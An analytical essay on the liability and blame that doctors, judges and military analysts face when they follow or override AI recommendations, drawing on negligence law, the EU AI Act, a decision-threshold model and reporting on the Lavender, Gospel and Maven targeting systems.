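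The idea of a liability sink mostly concerns clinicians who accept wrong recommendations. If Lawton and colleagues are right, a doctor who follows the machine is legally liable for its mistakes as if they were her own. But she can also face a claim for rejecting its advice. The New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports a warning from the Medical Protection Society, an organisation that defends doctors, that current law leaves the NHS and its staff "unfairly exposed". Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, quotes the Society's view that a clinician who rejects a sound output risks an allegation of negligence, while one who follows an unsound output becomes the obvious person to sue. The Society has an interest here, because it wants Parliament to move some liability to developers. Its account of the law is still close to what *Bolam*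 implies, that neither accepting nor rejecting a recommendation protects a clinician in itself.

Lawton and colleagues suggest that the diabetes program, instead of recommending insulin, could predict the patient's blood sugar and risk of heart attack under each treatment and leave the comparison to doctor and patient. The doctor would then have no recommendation on file to override. They admit that she might still be liable, but think she would accept liability more willingly for a decision that she understood and had made. They also mention a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for insurance schemes in which clinicians and software companies would share the cost of harm from AI.

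### Few precedents

Clinicians have almost no court judgments on care delivered with AI to learn from. In guidance last updated in September 2026, NHS Resolution describes this area of law as still developing and not yet clarified by relevant cases. It asks NHS organisations to report possible claims early because AI is still relatively new. Precedents may also come slowly, because claims that end without formal legal proceedings produce no ruling that other doctors could rely on. According to NHS Resolution, a record 84% of clinical negligence claims ended this way in 2025/26.

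NHS Resolution expects arguments over whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately or failed to apply her own judgement, whether she used it in line with guidance, training and regulatory approval, and whether anyone disregarded its known limitations. These are mainly concerns about trusting the AI too much. The list does not include a clinician who rejected a correct recommendation, although the point about guidance could apply to her if her hospital had told staff to act on every alert.

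The body that pays the claims thus seems to expect more trouble from wrong acceptances, while Bernstein's mock jurors were harsher on wrong overrides. These are compatible, since people agree with the software far more often than they disagree. Wrong acceptances could therefore produce more claims even if a claim over a wrong override were more likely to succeed. Nobody has published the figures that would show whether this is so.

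### What clinicians say they fear

Doctors in interviews describe fear of both wrongly overriding software and wrongly following it. For *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors in one health system in the American Midwest in early 2022. They used invented cases, including one about software that identifies patients at risk of suicide. A family doctor imagined talking to a patient the software had flagged and judging him not to be in immediate danger, after which the patient killed himself. The doctor wondered whether the flag would make him liable. The radiology experiments involved the same kind of error, a doctor wrongly overriding the software. A psychiatrist imagined a colleague who trusted the software and whose patient then died, and thought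 this would still be the psychiatrist's fault.

*Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (Cooper, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 NHS clinicians in England about a program that would help to choose treatment for patients with several long-term conditions. Three raised concerns about the legal consequences of not following its recommendation, while two thought that AI would protect them by improving the record of why they had chosen a treatment. To illustrate the first concern, the paper quotes a family doctor who wanted the technology company to accept liability "if it gets it wrong", which sounds more like a fear of following bad advice than of overriding the program.

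Huang, George and colleagues (2023), in *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?*, interviewed 30 hospital doctors in India and 15 in Singapore about a future AI system for choosing antibiotics. Most thought they would be liable because they make the final decision. A resident in Singapore explained that doctors are free to follow or override the system unless it is a "hard stop". Some thought the hospital should share responsibility if it made the system mandatory.

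In all three studies, most participants had never used the tools they were asked about. Eighteen of Cooper's 20 had little or no experience of AI in health care, and the Indian hospital had no decision-support system. Interviewees also tend to mention liability when an interviewer raises risk, so the studies cannot show how often fear of liability changes a treatment. They do suggest that a doctor who has thought about lawsuits will not expect agreeing with the machine to protect them from one.

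Some doctors might avoid the conflict by not consulting the aid. Tinglong Dai, a business scholar at Johns Hopkins, built a mathematical model of doctors who want to avoid lawsuits. In the model, they overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them. They avoid it in uncertain cases, where one would expect them to use it, because a doctor who asks for advice and then departs from it has created evidence against herself. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it fits the finding by Pezzo, Nash and colleagues that readers thought no worse of a physician who did not consult an available aid.

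### When a chatbot has no institution behind it

Courts, by contrast, have not excused lawyers for relying on a chatbot's answers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2025 the High Court in London referred lawyers to their professional regulators in two cases involving citations to non-existent judgments.

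The lawyers' position differs from the radiologist's partly because no court or employer had told them to use a chatbot for legal research, so they could not say that they had followed the approved procedure. Their error was also easier to prevent and to prove, because a lawyer can check in minutes whether a case exists, whereas two careful radiologists can disagree about a faint shadow. In *Mata* the judge also objected that the lawyers kept defending the invented decisions after the court questioned them. These cases therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from institutional backing, but they do show that courts will severely punish people for accepting a wrong output when checking was easy and nobody did it.

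NHS Resolution applies a similar principle to medicine, saying that clinicians should check an AI result before they act on it, as they would with any other test. But a radiologist who looks at a scan again gets only her own opinion, and if it conflicts with the software's, the disagreement remains. Lawton and colleagues point out that when doctors decide first and consult the AI afterwards, this settles the matter only if the two agree.

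### What adoption changes

Adopting a system often gives it no additional formal authority. Lawton and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that requires a health professional to make the final decision, and NHS Resolution describes AI as support for clinical judgement unless someone has explicitly authorised a larger role.

In practice, doctors may take an institution's approval of a tool as assurance that it is reliable, but they differ in how far they rely on that approval. One of the family doctors in Cooper's study said he would not double-check the tool's output, because he assumed that it had gone through the right clinical governance and because checking would defeat its purpose. A trainee in the same study said she would check the output and would not trust it. An Indian consultant told Huang and colleagues that the hospital teaches its junior doctors to consult its own antibiotic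 guidelines, and that staff would use another resource if someone showed them it was useful.

Adoption can also remove the choice in Dai's model of whether to consult the software. A radiologist who has to open the software can leave it closed in a doubtful case. If the hospital runs it on every scan and stores the result, a recommendation is always on file, and her report either matches it or departs from it. She may then have overridden the software without having chosen to consult it.

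Rules can make agreement with a system the default. In Huang's study, a doctor in Singapore said the hospital's existing rule-based antibiotic system interfered with her work when it went against a treatment she had already chosen. Kentucky's bail law had a similar effect, since it required judges to give a reason only when they departed from its recommendation.

NHS Resolution advises organisations to keep an audit trail of how clinicians considered the AI's output, and to document "any reasons for following or overriding" its recommendations. If staff applied this evenly, they would write as much when they agreed as when they disagreed. But employers have little reason to insist on that, because hundreds of notes recording that the doctor agreed would take time to write and teach them little. Staff will therefore probably explain their decision when they override a recommendation and only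 sign the file when they follow it.

Written reasons can help a person who departs from the system. Suppose the radiologist notes that the flagged spot is an old calcium deposit, visible on a scan from three years ago. If she is wrong, her note is good evidence that she looked and reasoned as a responsible colleague might, which is what *Bolam* requires. A bare "disagree" would do her more harm than good. Two of Cooper's clinicians expected better records to protect them in this way. But the note also proves that she saw the warning, and when she writes it she cannot know whether a lawyer will use it for or against her.

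A rule that staff must act on the system's advice goes further, because any departure then breaks an instruction. The employer can discipline a clinician for that even if no patient is harmed, and a claimant can argue that the clinician ignored her own hospital's guidance. Huang's interviewees saw that such a rule also strengthens the case for holding the hospital responsible when the system is wrong. A hospital that wants staff to follow the system but does not want that liability would have to keep the system formally optional and rely on habit, training and the trouble of writing reasons for a departure.

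A junior doctor in Singapore told Huang and colleagues that if the senior clinician does not want to follow the recommendation, the junior has no choice. Hierarchy can therefore lead a doctor to override a recommendation as well as to follow one. The order also protects the junior doctor, since the person who gave it carries more of the legal responsibility. Requiring a supervisor to approve overrides could offer the same protection. But overriding would then take a conversation that agreeing does not, and the requirement would be a real obstacle where supervisors are hard to reach.

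### Reading an override rate

Institutions that keep such records can count how often staff depart from the system, but the count is easy to misread. A very low rate could mean that staff are afraid to disagree, that they have stopped paying attention, or that the tool is rarely wrong. The next table uses invented numbers for four workplaces, each with 1,000 recommendations.

| Workplace | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Override rate | Errors followed |
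|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, attentive staff | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| Poor tool, deferential staff | 100 | 9 | 1 | 1% | 91 |
| Poor tool, attentive staff | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10% | 20 |
| Good tool, distrustful staff | 10 | 9 | 91 | 10% | 1 |

The first two workplaces have the same override rate, but staff in one of them follow 91 wrong recommendations. A manager with a 1% target would be satisfied with both and would push the third to become more like the second. The rate is informative only if someone later finds out which recommendations were wrong.

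Where that is impossible, it helps to know what people would have decided without the advice. The trial in Dane County measured this by withholding the risk score in about half the cases, and most of the disagreement remained when judges saw the advice. An agency that gives the advice in every case can tell how often its staff depart from it, but not how often they give up their own judgement to follow it.

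A high override rate is just as ambiguous. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which physicians tended to override rule-based systems when a patient's situation was complicated, which could reflect good judgement about the limits of simple rules. But a family doctor told Stroud and colleagues that he quickly clicks through some warnings to get them off his screen, which also raises the override rate but involves no decision.

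Hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, show why the tool needs monitoring as much as the staff. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an external test of a sepsis model already in use. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, slightly worse than the weakest of the pretrial risk tools did with defendants, and routine use had not revealed the problem. A nurse who overrode many of its alerts would probably have been right about a good number of them. An employer who counted those overrides as poor compliance would have corrected her and left the model's fault in place.

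NHS Resolution, by contrast, recommends monitoring the tools for "drift", the gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change, and telling staff how to raise concerns about an output. Overrides could serve as an early warning, provided that staff record them honestly. Staff are less likely to do so if they think the record will appear in their appraisal.

### A right to disregard the output

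The European Union's AI Act will strengthen the legal basis for overriding an AI system. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

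These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The new dates for high-risk systems are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

Article 14 covers what the overseer can do, but not how an employer should treat her if she overrides the system in good faith and turns out to be wrong. National negligence law would still decide whether she was careless. A hospital or a court service could comply with the article by providing a working override button, and still require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each use. Article 26 may protect her more because it requires that overseers have "authority", and a person who expects punishment for using a power arguably does not have it. No court has yet had to decide this.

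The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an analyst in a European army who rejects a target nomination from such a system cannot rely on Article 14.

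## How far does expected blame shift a careful decision?

An analyst's override threshold is how probable a software error must seem before she rejects a target nomination. If she expects blame for a wrong override, her threshold rises, and she approves nominations she would otherwise have stopped. In the invented example below, expected blame raises the threshold from 20% to 50% or 67%, and the real harm grows by between a third and nearly 100%. Field evidence suggests that people shift their decisions when one kind of error becomes more embarrassing. No published experiment appears to have measured how large this shift is when people can override a decision aid.

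### Two actions and two errors

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who chooses between a safe action and a risky one after a computer has recommended one of them. For a judge, jailing a defendant is the safe action and releasing him is the risky one. She incurs a loss *a* if she jails a defendant who would not have offended, and a loss *b* if she releases one who goes on to offend.

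Without advice, a careful judge compares the expected loss from releasing a defendant with the expected loss from jailing him. If p is the chance that he will offend, a is the loss from a needless detention and b is the loss from a bad release, the expected loss is p × b if she releases him and (1 − p) × a if she jails him. Jailing has the lower expected loss once p exceeds a / (a + b). The worse a bad release is compared with a needless detention, the less risk she should accept.

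McLaughlin and Spiess then add an extra loss that the judge feels only if she goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. They call these preferences recommendation-dependent. The extra loss is d if she wrongly plays safe when advised to take the risk, and e if she wrongly takes the risk when advised to play safe. Each loss moves her threshold towards the advice.

| Computer's advice | She plays safe when the chance of a bad outcome exceeds |
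|---|---|
| None | a / (a + b) |
| Take the risk | (a + d) / (a + b + d) |
| Play safe | a / (a + b + e) |

The advice also gives the judge information that changes p, which is useful, but the change in her threshold isn't, because d and e are burdens on her and don't benefit the defendant or the public.

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why someone might feel the extra loss. The first is institutional. A bad result may lead to an audit or a lawsuit, and a hiring manager can explain a poor hire more easily if the pre-employment test was favourable. The second is psychological. People tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and a person who treats the recommendation as her starting point will feel any harm from departing from it as a loss. This could lead her to follow advice too often even if nobody would ever blame her.

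### What the person stops adding

As the extra loss from blame grows, the person follows the recommendation more often, and the actual harm from her decisions increases or at best stays the same. If the extra loss is very large, she overrides the recommendation only when she is nearly certain it is wrong.

This does harm because the person is there to contribute information the software doesn't have. A judge, unlike an algorithm trained on past cases, hears the defendant answer questions. Suppose his answers leave her fairly sure that he is a good risk, but the algorithm has recommended jail. If she jails him anyway, her decision is the same as if she had never met him. The harm is greatest in difficult cases. A judge who is sure of the right answer does not expect to err, so the extra blame for a wrong override hardly affects her, but when either choice could easily be wrong, avoiding blame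 may determine her decision.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can make a person's decisions worse if the extra loss is high enough and she knows much more than the software. Without the extra loss, a recommendation could not worsen the decisions of someone who understands it, since she could always ignore it.

The argument assumes that the person and the institution weigh the two errors the same way. McLaughlin and Spiess note that if they don't, pressure to follow the recommendation may improve decisions. For example, a judge who gives too little weight to the harm of needless detention might decide better if she feared blame for overriding a lenient recommendation. Some institutions would defend a penalty for overrides on this ground, but the strength of that defence depends on their evidence that staff were weighing the errors badly before.

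### A hundred nominations

When the model is applied to target review, approving a nomination is the risky action and rejecting it is the safe one. All the numbers that follow are invented. A wrongly approved strike counts as a loss of 4 and a wrongly rejected nomination as a loss of 1. After seeing the software's advice and her own evidence, the analyst assigns probability q to the nomination being false.

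Without extra blame, she should reject when q exceeds 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If she expects an override penalty of 3, a wrong rejection feels like a loss of 4 rather than 1, and her threshold rises to 4 / (4 + 4), or 50%. Suppose she also expects cover, which makes a wrong approval feel half as bad. McLaughlin and Spiess's model doesn't include cover, but it is easy to add. The felt loss from a wrong approval falls from 4 to 2, and the threshold rises to 4 / (4 + 2), or 67%.

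She receives 100 nominations and puts q at 5% for 70 of them, 30% for 20 and 60% for 10. Her estimates are correct, so on average 3.5, 6 and 6 of these are false. The table shows what she does under five expectations of blame. The real cost counts 4 for every false nomination she approves and 1 for every real target she rejects, however she feels about these errors.

| What she expects | Felt cost of wrong rejection / wrong approval | Threshold | Nominations rejected | False ones approved | Real targets rejected | Real cost |
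|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra blame | 1 / 4 | 20% | 30 | 3.5 | 18 | 32 |
| Penalty of 3 | 4 / 4 | 50% | 10 | 9.5 | 4 | 42 |
| Penalty of 3, and cover | 4 / 2 | 67% | 0 | 15.5 | 0 | 62 |
| Cover only | 1 / 2 | 33% | 10 | 9.5 | 4 | 42 |
| 3 more for either error | 4 / 7 | 36% | 10 | 9.5 | 4 | 42 |

For a nomination with a 60% chance of being false, the real expected cost is 2.4 if she approves it and 0.4 if she rejects it. With both the penalty and cover, approving feels like 1.2 and rejecting like 1.6, so she approves a strike that she believes is probably a mistake. She also approves every other nomination, so the result is what the software would have produced without her.

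The last row matters because of Ozer and colleagues' drunk-driving case, in which readers blamed the judge slightly more whether she followed the algorithm or overrode it. Equal extra blame for both errors still shifts the threshold, because the threshold depends on the ratio between the felt costs. Adding 3 to each turns a ratio of 4 to 1 into one of less than 2 to 1, so the analyst fears a wrong strike less relative to a missed target. Her threshold stays the same only if the extra blame is proportional to the real costs.

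A penalty and cover also differ at the extremes. Even a huge penalty for wrong overrides doesn't stop her from rejecting a nomination she knows is false, because that override can't be wrong. Complete cover removes her reason to reject anything, since a wrong approval then has no consequences for her. McLaughlin and Spiess discuss a third kind of pressure, a fixed penalty for any departure from the advice, right or wrong, such as having to write a justification. In this example, a fixed penalty of 0.6 raises the threshold to 32%, so she would approve the 20 nominations at 30%. With a fixed penalty above 4, she would approve even a nomination she knew was false.

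The large jumps in the table come partly from sorting the nominations into three groups. McLaughlin and Spiess use a smoother example, in which the software and the person each see a number between 0 and 1, and the case is bad if they add up to 1 or more. If the software nominates when its number is at most one half, a quarter of its nominations are false. With the same costs as before, an analyst who expects no extra blame rejects 40 nominations in 100, at a real cost of 20. With the penalty she rejects 25, at a cost of 31, and with both the penalty and cover she rejects 17, at a cost of 47. Approving everything would cost 100, so she still avoids more than half of that cost. Blame would lead her to approve every nomination only if her doubts never became very strong.

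### What the example takes for granted

The example assumes that the analyst knows the cost of each error. In reality nobody can put a figure on a family killed by mistake or a commander who got away, and the result is sensitive to the figures. If a wrongly approved strike cost 20 instead of 4, she would reject all 100 nominations when she expected no extra blame, because even a 5% chance of error would be too high. The real cost would be 84.5, all from rejecting real targets. A penalty of 3 would make her approve the 70 least doubtful nominations, for a real cost of 88. That is an increase of about 4%, compared with 31% in the first example.

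Her doubt is also calibrated, meaning that of the nominations she gives a 30% chance of being false, 30% are. Automation bias would make this assumption false. If she trusted the software too much and gave those 20 nominations only a 10% chance of being false, she would approve them even if she had no fear of blame. She also needs time to form a doubt.

The model assumes that a single person makes the decision. If a lawyer or commander reviews her approvals, the reviewer will stop some false nominations, and the real cost will be lower than in the table. But she may approve more readily if she expects someone else to catch her mistakes, and the reviewer may assume that she has already checked. The model does not include these effects.

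The penalty of 3 is the most doubtful input. McLaughlin and Spiess expect institutions to punish people less for playing safe against risky advice than for taking a risk against safe advice, because errors made by playing safe, such as needless detentions, usually stay hidden. If a wrongly rejected target also goes unnoticed, the analyst may face little penalty for rejecting it. But if the target later attacks somebody and her rejection is in the log, her position is more like that of a judge who released a dangerous man.

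Their psychological explanation also implies a smaller penalty. It makes the extra loss proportional to the real cost of the error, so a penalty of 3 on a real cost of 1 would require her to feel a loss four times as strongly as an equal gain. If she felt it twice as strongly, the penalty would be 1 and the threshold 33%, which would still be enough for her to approve the 20 nominations at 30%.

### Do people decide this way?

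A test of the model would vary the penalty for wrongly rejecting advice while keeping the advice the same. Researchers could then infer the penalty people expect from how likely they must think the advice is to be wrong before they reject it. If wrongly rejecting advice does 1 unit of harm and wrongly following it does 4, someone who starts to reject advice only when she thinks it has a 50% chance of being wrong behaves as if she expected a penalty of 3.

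McLaughlin and Spiess have since run an experiment on a related question, though they did not vary the penalty. They registered the plan in advance in *An Online Experiment on Compliance to Recommendation Algorithms in a Hiring Task* (2023) and report the results in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024). Each participant decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants and earned a $2 bonus if one randomly chosen decision was correct. Participants knew the job each applicant wanted, and the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. Every engineering applicant was good, as were 60% of those in sales and 40% of those in communications. Used perfectly, either kind of information alone would produce the right decision 76% of the time.

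| Advice | Correct decisions | Advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| The algorithm's best guess about all applicants | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Its best guess about sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% | 25.6% |

Participants often overrode the algorithm when it advised against an engineer, and they were right to. The group that overrode more often also made better decisions, because its algorithm concentrated on the applicants whom participants were unsure about. So people can use what only they know when the two errors carry the same loss and defying the advice adds none. This is the model's zero-penalty case, and it suggests that people don't follow advice merely because they cannot bring themselves to disagree. But participants were somewhat erratic even about engineers, and about 35% of those who began the survey were excluded for failing the comprehension questions.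 Those who took part could also see an explanation of how their algorithm worked, which few professionals have.

Professional tennis offers better evidence that people change their threshold when the consequences of their errors change. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied the introduction of challenges in 2006. Players could ask for a review by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that calculates where the ball landed, and the stadium saw the result. If an official had wrongly called a ball in, the correction usually settled the point. But a wrong "out" call stopped the rally, so the chair umpire had to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players could dispute that decision.

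Officials became more willing to call close balls in. The rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. The rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm inside. Accuracy on all balls within 100 mm of the line did not get worse. The officials seem to have traded one kind of error for another, as we would expect from the model if the awkward correction made wrong "out" calls feel worse. Their behaviour within matches fits this too. Officials were 11.5 points more likely to call later close balls in after a challenge overturned an "out" call than after a challenge upheld one.

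Hawk-Eye reviewed these calls after the officials had made them, so nobody overrode any advice. The officials may have learned from the corrections, and Almog and colleagues cannot separate learning from embarrassment. They had 109 matches from before the change and 589 from after it, and tournaments did not adopt the system at random. Among tournaments that appear in both periods, the contrast between errors just outside and just inside the line shrank from 14.5 points to 10.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Almog and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies of baseball's new challenge system, which found that umpires adjusted their decisions similarly.

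The closest evidence involving advice is Albright's finding that Kentucky judges became more lenient after a recommendation that told them nothing new about defendants.

Other people's opinions can also push a person away from the advice. The model does not allow for this because its extra losses cannot be negative. Almog and colleagues describe two 2025 experiments by David Almog. In one, people disregarded AI recommendations because they cared how they looked to others, even though no money depended on it. In the other, workers used AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. If an analyst's colleagues think less of people who rely on the machine, she has a reason to override that works against the penalty. If that reason made a wrong approval feel like a loss of 6 instead of 4, a penalty of 3 would raise her threshold to 40% instead of 50%.

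There is less evidence on cover. One possibility is that people who follow the machine come to see it as responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants oversaw a simulated drone through ten critical situations, and an AI system left them six, four, two or one of six possible actions. Participants did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible when the AI left them fewer choices. But the AI restricted their options rather than recommending one, and the participants knew that no real person could be hurt.

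## What does an analyst risk by rejecting a target that a machine has nominated?

An analyst probably risks more trouble with superiors by rejecting a target than by approving it, but the evidence is indirect. Israeli intelligence officers have described commanders who demanded more targets, and reviews that sometimes took seconds. They also said the army expected a share of wrong strikes and blamed nobody in particular for them, so officers who approved a target faced almost no risk of blame. The fullest published testimony includes no officer who rejected a nomination because he doubted the software, so we can't tell from it whether anyone was penalized for doing so.

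### From nomination to strike

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used two systems to help identify targets in Gaza. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other physical objects, while Lavender assesses people. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Lavender scores how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant raises the score, as does changing phone numbers often.

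In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes a chain of human decisions. The Gospel suggests an object for an analyst to examine. She checks the sources behind the suggestion and decides whether the object meets the legal definition of a military objective. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. Finally, an operational commander weighs the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians and decides whether to strike. The statement gives no duration for any step.

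Before the war, according to the Post, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it before it entered the "target bank", a list of targets ready to strike. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had produced 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the Gospel produced 100 a day.

The American process depends on the kind of target. According to Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, analysts add a fixed site such as a naval base to a list compiled over decades, which US Central Command maintains and military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers look at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice something odd they can ask for software to compare satellite images. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands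 of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, adds that a commander makes the final decision. Target vetting, a further check of the underlying intelligence, is optional.

In both countries, the first analyst's approval passes to other people, who can stop it and who share responsibility for it, but her rejection may go no further. She may therefore be the only person who made the decision if she wrongly rejects a rocket store, whereas an intelligence officer and a commander will also have approved any home she wrongly approves as a target. This is an inference from the official procedures, which do not cover what happens to rejected nominations.

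### The 20-second check

*Lavender*, Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said that about two weeks into the war, the army checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the Lavender system had marked, found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and then gave sweeping approval to use the system's lists. Officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each name, and the army asked them to treat the system's output much like an order.

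For suspected junior militants, the remaining check was whether the person was male, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human". The army still assessed the expected harm to civilians afterwards, but officers said that in the first weeks it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

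Checking that the target was male could not catch the most common mistake that B. described. A man might give his phone to a son or brother, who would also pass the check, and the army would then bomb the wrong man in his house with his family.

The IDF rejects this account. The table compares its statement with what officers and other people familiar with the systems told reporters.

| | IDF statement | Testimony |
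|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, which does not list people eligible for attack | A system whose marks officers treated much like orders (Abraham) |
| Check by an analyst | Independent examination of every target | For junior suspects, a check that the person was male (Abraham); three minutes to five hours (The Washington Post) |
| Evidence needed | The software's output can never be the sole basis | Two pieces of human-derived intelligence before the war, then one, and sometimes none (The Washington Post) |
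| Harm to civilians | Assessed for each strike | A fixed number of deaths allowed for each junior suspect (Abraham) |

The IDF also denies that its systems select targets autonomously, but the officers did not allege this. They said that people approved the targets without really checking them. The two accounts directly conflict on whether analysts examined each target. Even so, the written procedure may match the IDF's description, and units may have departed from it in the first weeks of the war.

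The officers are anonymous and their accounts are not fully consistent. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, although others said Lavender's lists were approved about two weeks into the war. The Post's sources also described times when being male was the only corroboration required, which supports Abraham's report unless the two investigations interviewed some of the same people. Human Rights Watch's release *Gaza* cautions that it has not been possible to document when and where the military used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The testimony is fairly good evidence that some units barely reviewed nominations early in the war, but weak evidence about how common this was or how analysts work now.

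### What 90% accuracy leaves to the analyst

Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. If the sample's 90% accuracy held for all of them, about 3,700 had no such affiliation. The true number could well have been higher. B. said that the army lowered the score needed for a strike when it ran short of targets, and lower scores should include more mistakes. The sample also measured only whether Lavender had marked the right kind of person, so it missed other errors. One officer said that the army had many times bombed a house when the intended target was not at home.

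An analyst who learns only that a nominated person is male cannot tell the wrongly marked men from the others, and must assign each the same 10% chance of being a mistake. In the invented example of the hundred nominations, a careful analyst with no fear of blame rejected a target once that chance exceeded 20%, so here she would approve every man on the list. Fear of blame could still have stopped an officer from looking further, but the procedure alone was enough to produce near-total approval.

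The answer reverses if a wrong strike on a family home is more than nine times as bad as leaving one junior militant alive. A 10% chance of error is then too high, and the analyst should reject every name that she cannot check further. The army had in effect decided how to weigh these two errors when it approved the lists, and a junior officer could not change that decision by rejecting one name.

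One of Abraham's sources defended the policy, saying that an intelligence officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander but not on a junior militant, and that in war one has to accept the machine's margin of error. That is a sensible way to divide scarce hours, but missing a junior militant also harms the army less than missing a commander, while bombing the wrong family does the same harm in both cases. An analyst should therefore need less doubt to reject a junior target than a senior one.

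The shortage of time may also have been less severe than this defence implies. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre around the clock early in the war. If they had divided 37,000 names among themselves and done nothing else, each soldier would have needed about 40 minutes in all at 20 seconds per name, about six hours at three minutes per name, and more than 600 hours at five hours per name. This calculation is rough, since the soldiers had other work, not all of them were analysts, and the list kept changing. It suggests that the army could have spent a few minutes on each name, though it could not have kept the old process.

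B. gave a different reason for trusting the software. Everyone in the unit had lost people on October 7, he said, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief could well distort an analyst's judgement, but an angry reviewer would be more likely to approve a bad nomination than to reject a good one. B.'s argument is therefore a better reason to let software propose targets than to stop checking its proposals.

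### Maven at war with Iran

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. Anthropic's language model Claude ranked the targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

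The United States used Maven in its war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks it was striking 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies estimate reported in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed. Military Times cites Defense Department data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. That figure covers only recognising objects in images, so it doesn't show how many strikes hit the wrong thing.

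Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in an interview quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours a day without a break, each target got about five minutes. Sankar was selling the system, and his figure covers planning rather than every later review. But a reviewer who had to keep up with one such planner would also have had no more than five minutes per target.

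### Pressure to approve

B. said that commanders shouted "Bring us more targets" at his unit, so an analyst who rejected names when the list ran short would have worked against an explicit demand. But C., another of Abraham's officers, said that if an attack fell through, his unit moved on because 36,000 other targets were waiting. With a list that long, one rejection would have made almost no difference to the army. The pressure to accept nominations was therefore probably strongest when targets were scarce. The army also lowered the required score on those days, so the nominations that most needed rejecting would have come when analysts were under the most pressure to accept them.

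Yossi Sariel, who took command of Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, in 2021, supported the demand for speed. In a book written under a pen name, he had called people a "human bottleneck" in the production of targets. Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* quotes a passage in which he imagines 1,500 new targets a day during a war. An analyst who spends five hours on one target and then rejects it is the kind of bottleneck Sariel hoped to remove.

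Command approval also helped officers settle doubts. One of Abraham's sources said that "mistakes were treated statistically", and that an officer who was unsure whether the machine was right knew that statistically it was fine and went ahead. Under that rule, a wrong approval counts as part of the expected 10% and nobody has to explain it. Officers therefore had almost as much protection from blame as the analyst in the invented example, who was fully protected and so had no reason to reject any target.

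The burden of proof had also moved. Under the two-source rule, a person stayed out of the target bank until analysts had found evidence against him. Once the army had approved Lavender's lists, he was a target unless somebody found a reason to remove him. That reason would often have to be evidence that he was *not* a militant, which is hard to find even for an ordinary man, since a lack of suspicious calls could also mean he is careful. Maven may have a similar effect if it drafts the legal case for each strike, because an analyst who disagrees has to build her own case unless the software also drafts arguments against striking.

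The Post reports that analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) found in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* that listening to the original audio of an intercepted call took an extra step. An analyst with 20 seconds could not take that step. One intelligence officer told them that he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, although the military says that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations.

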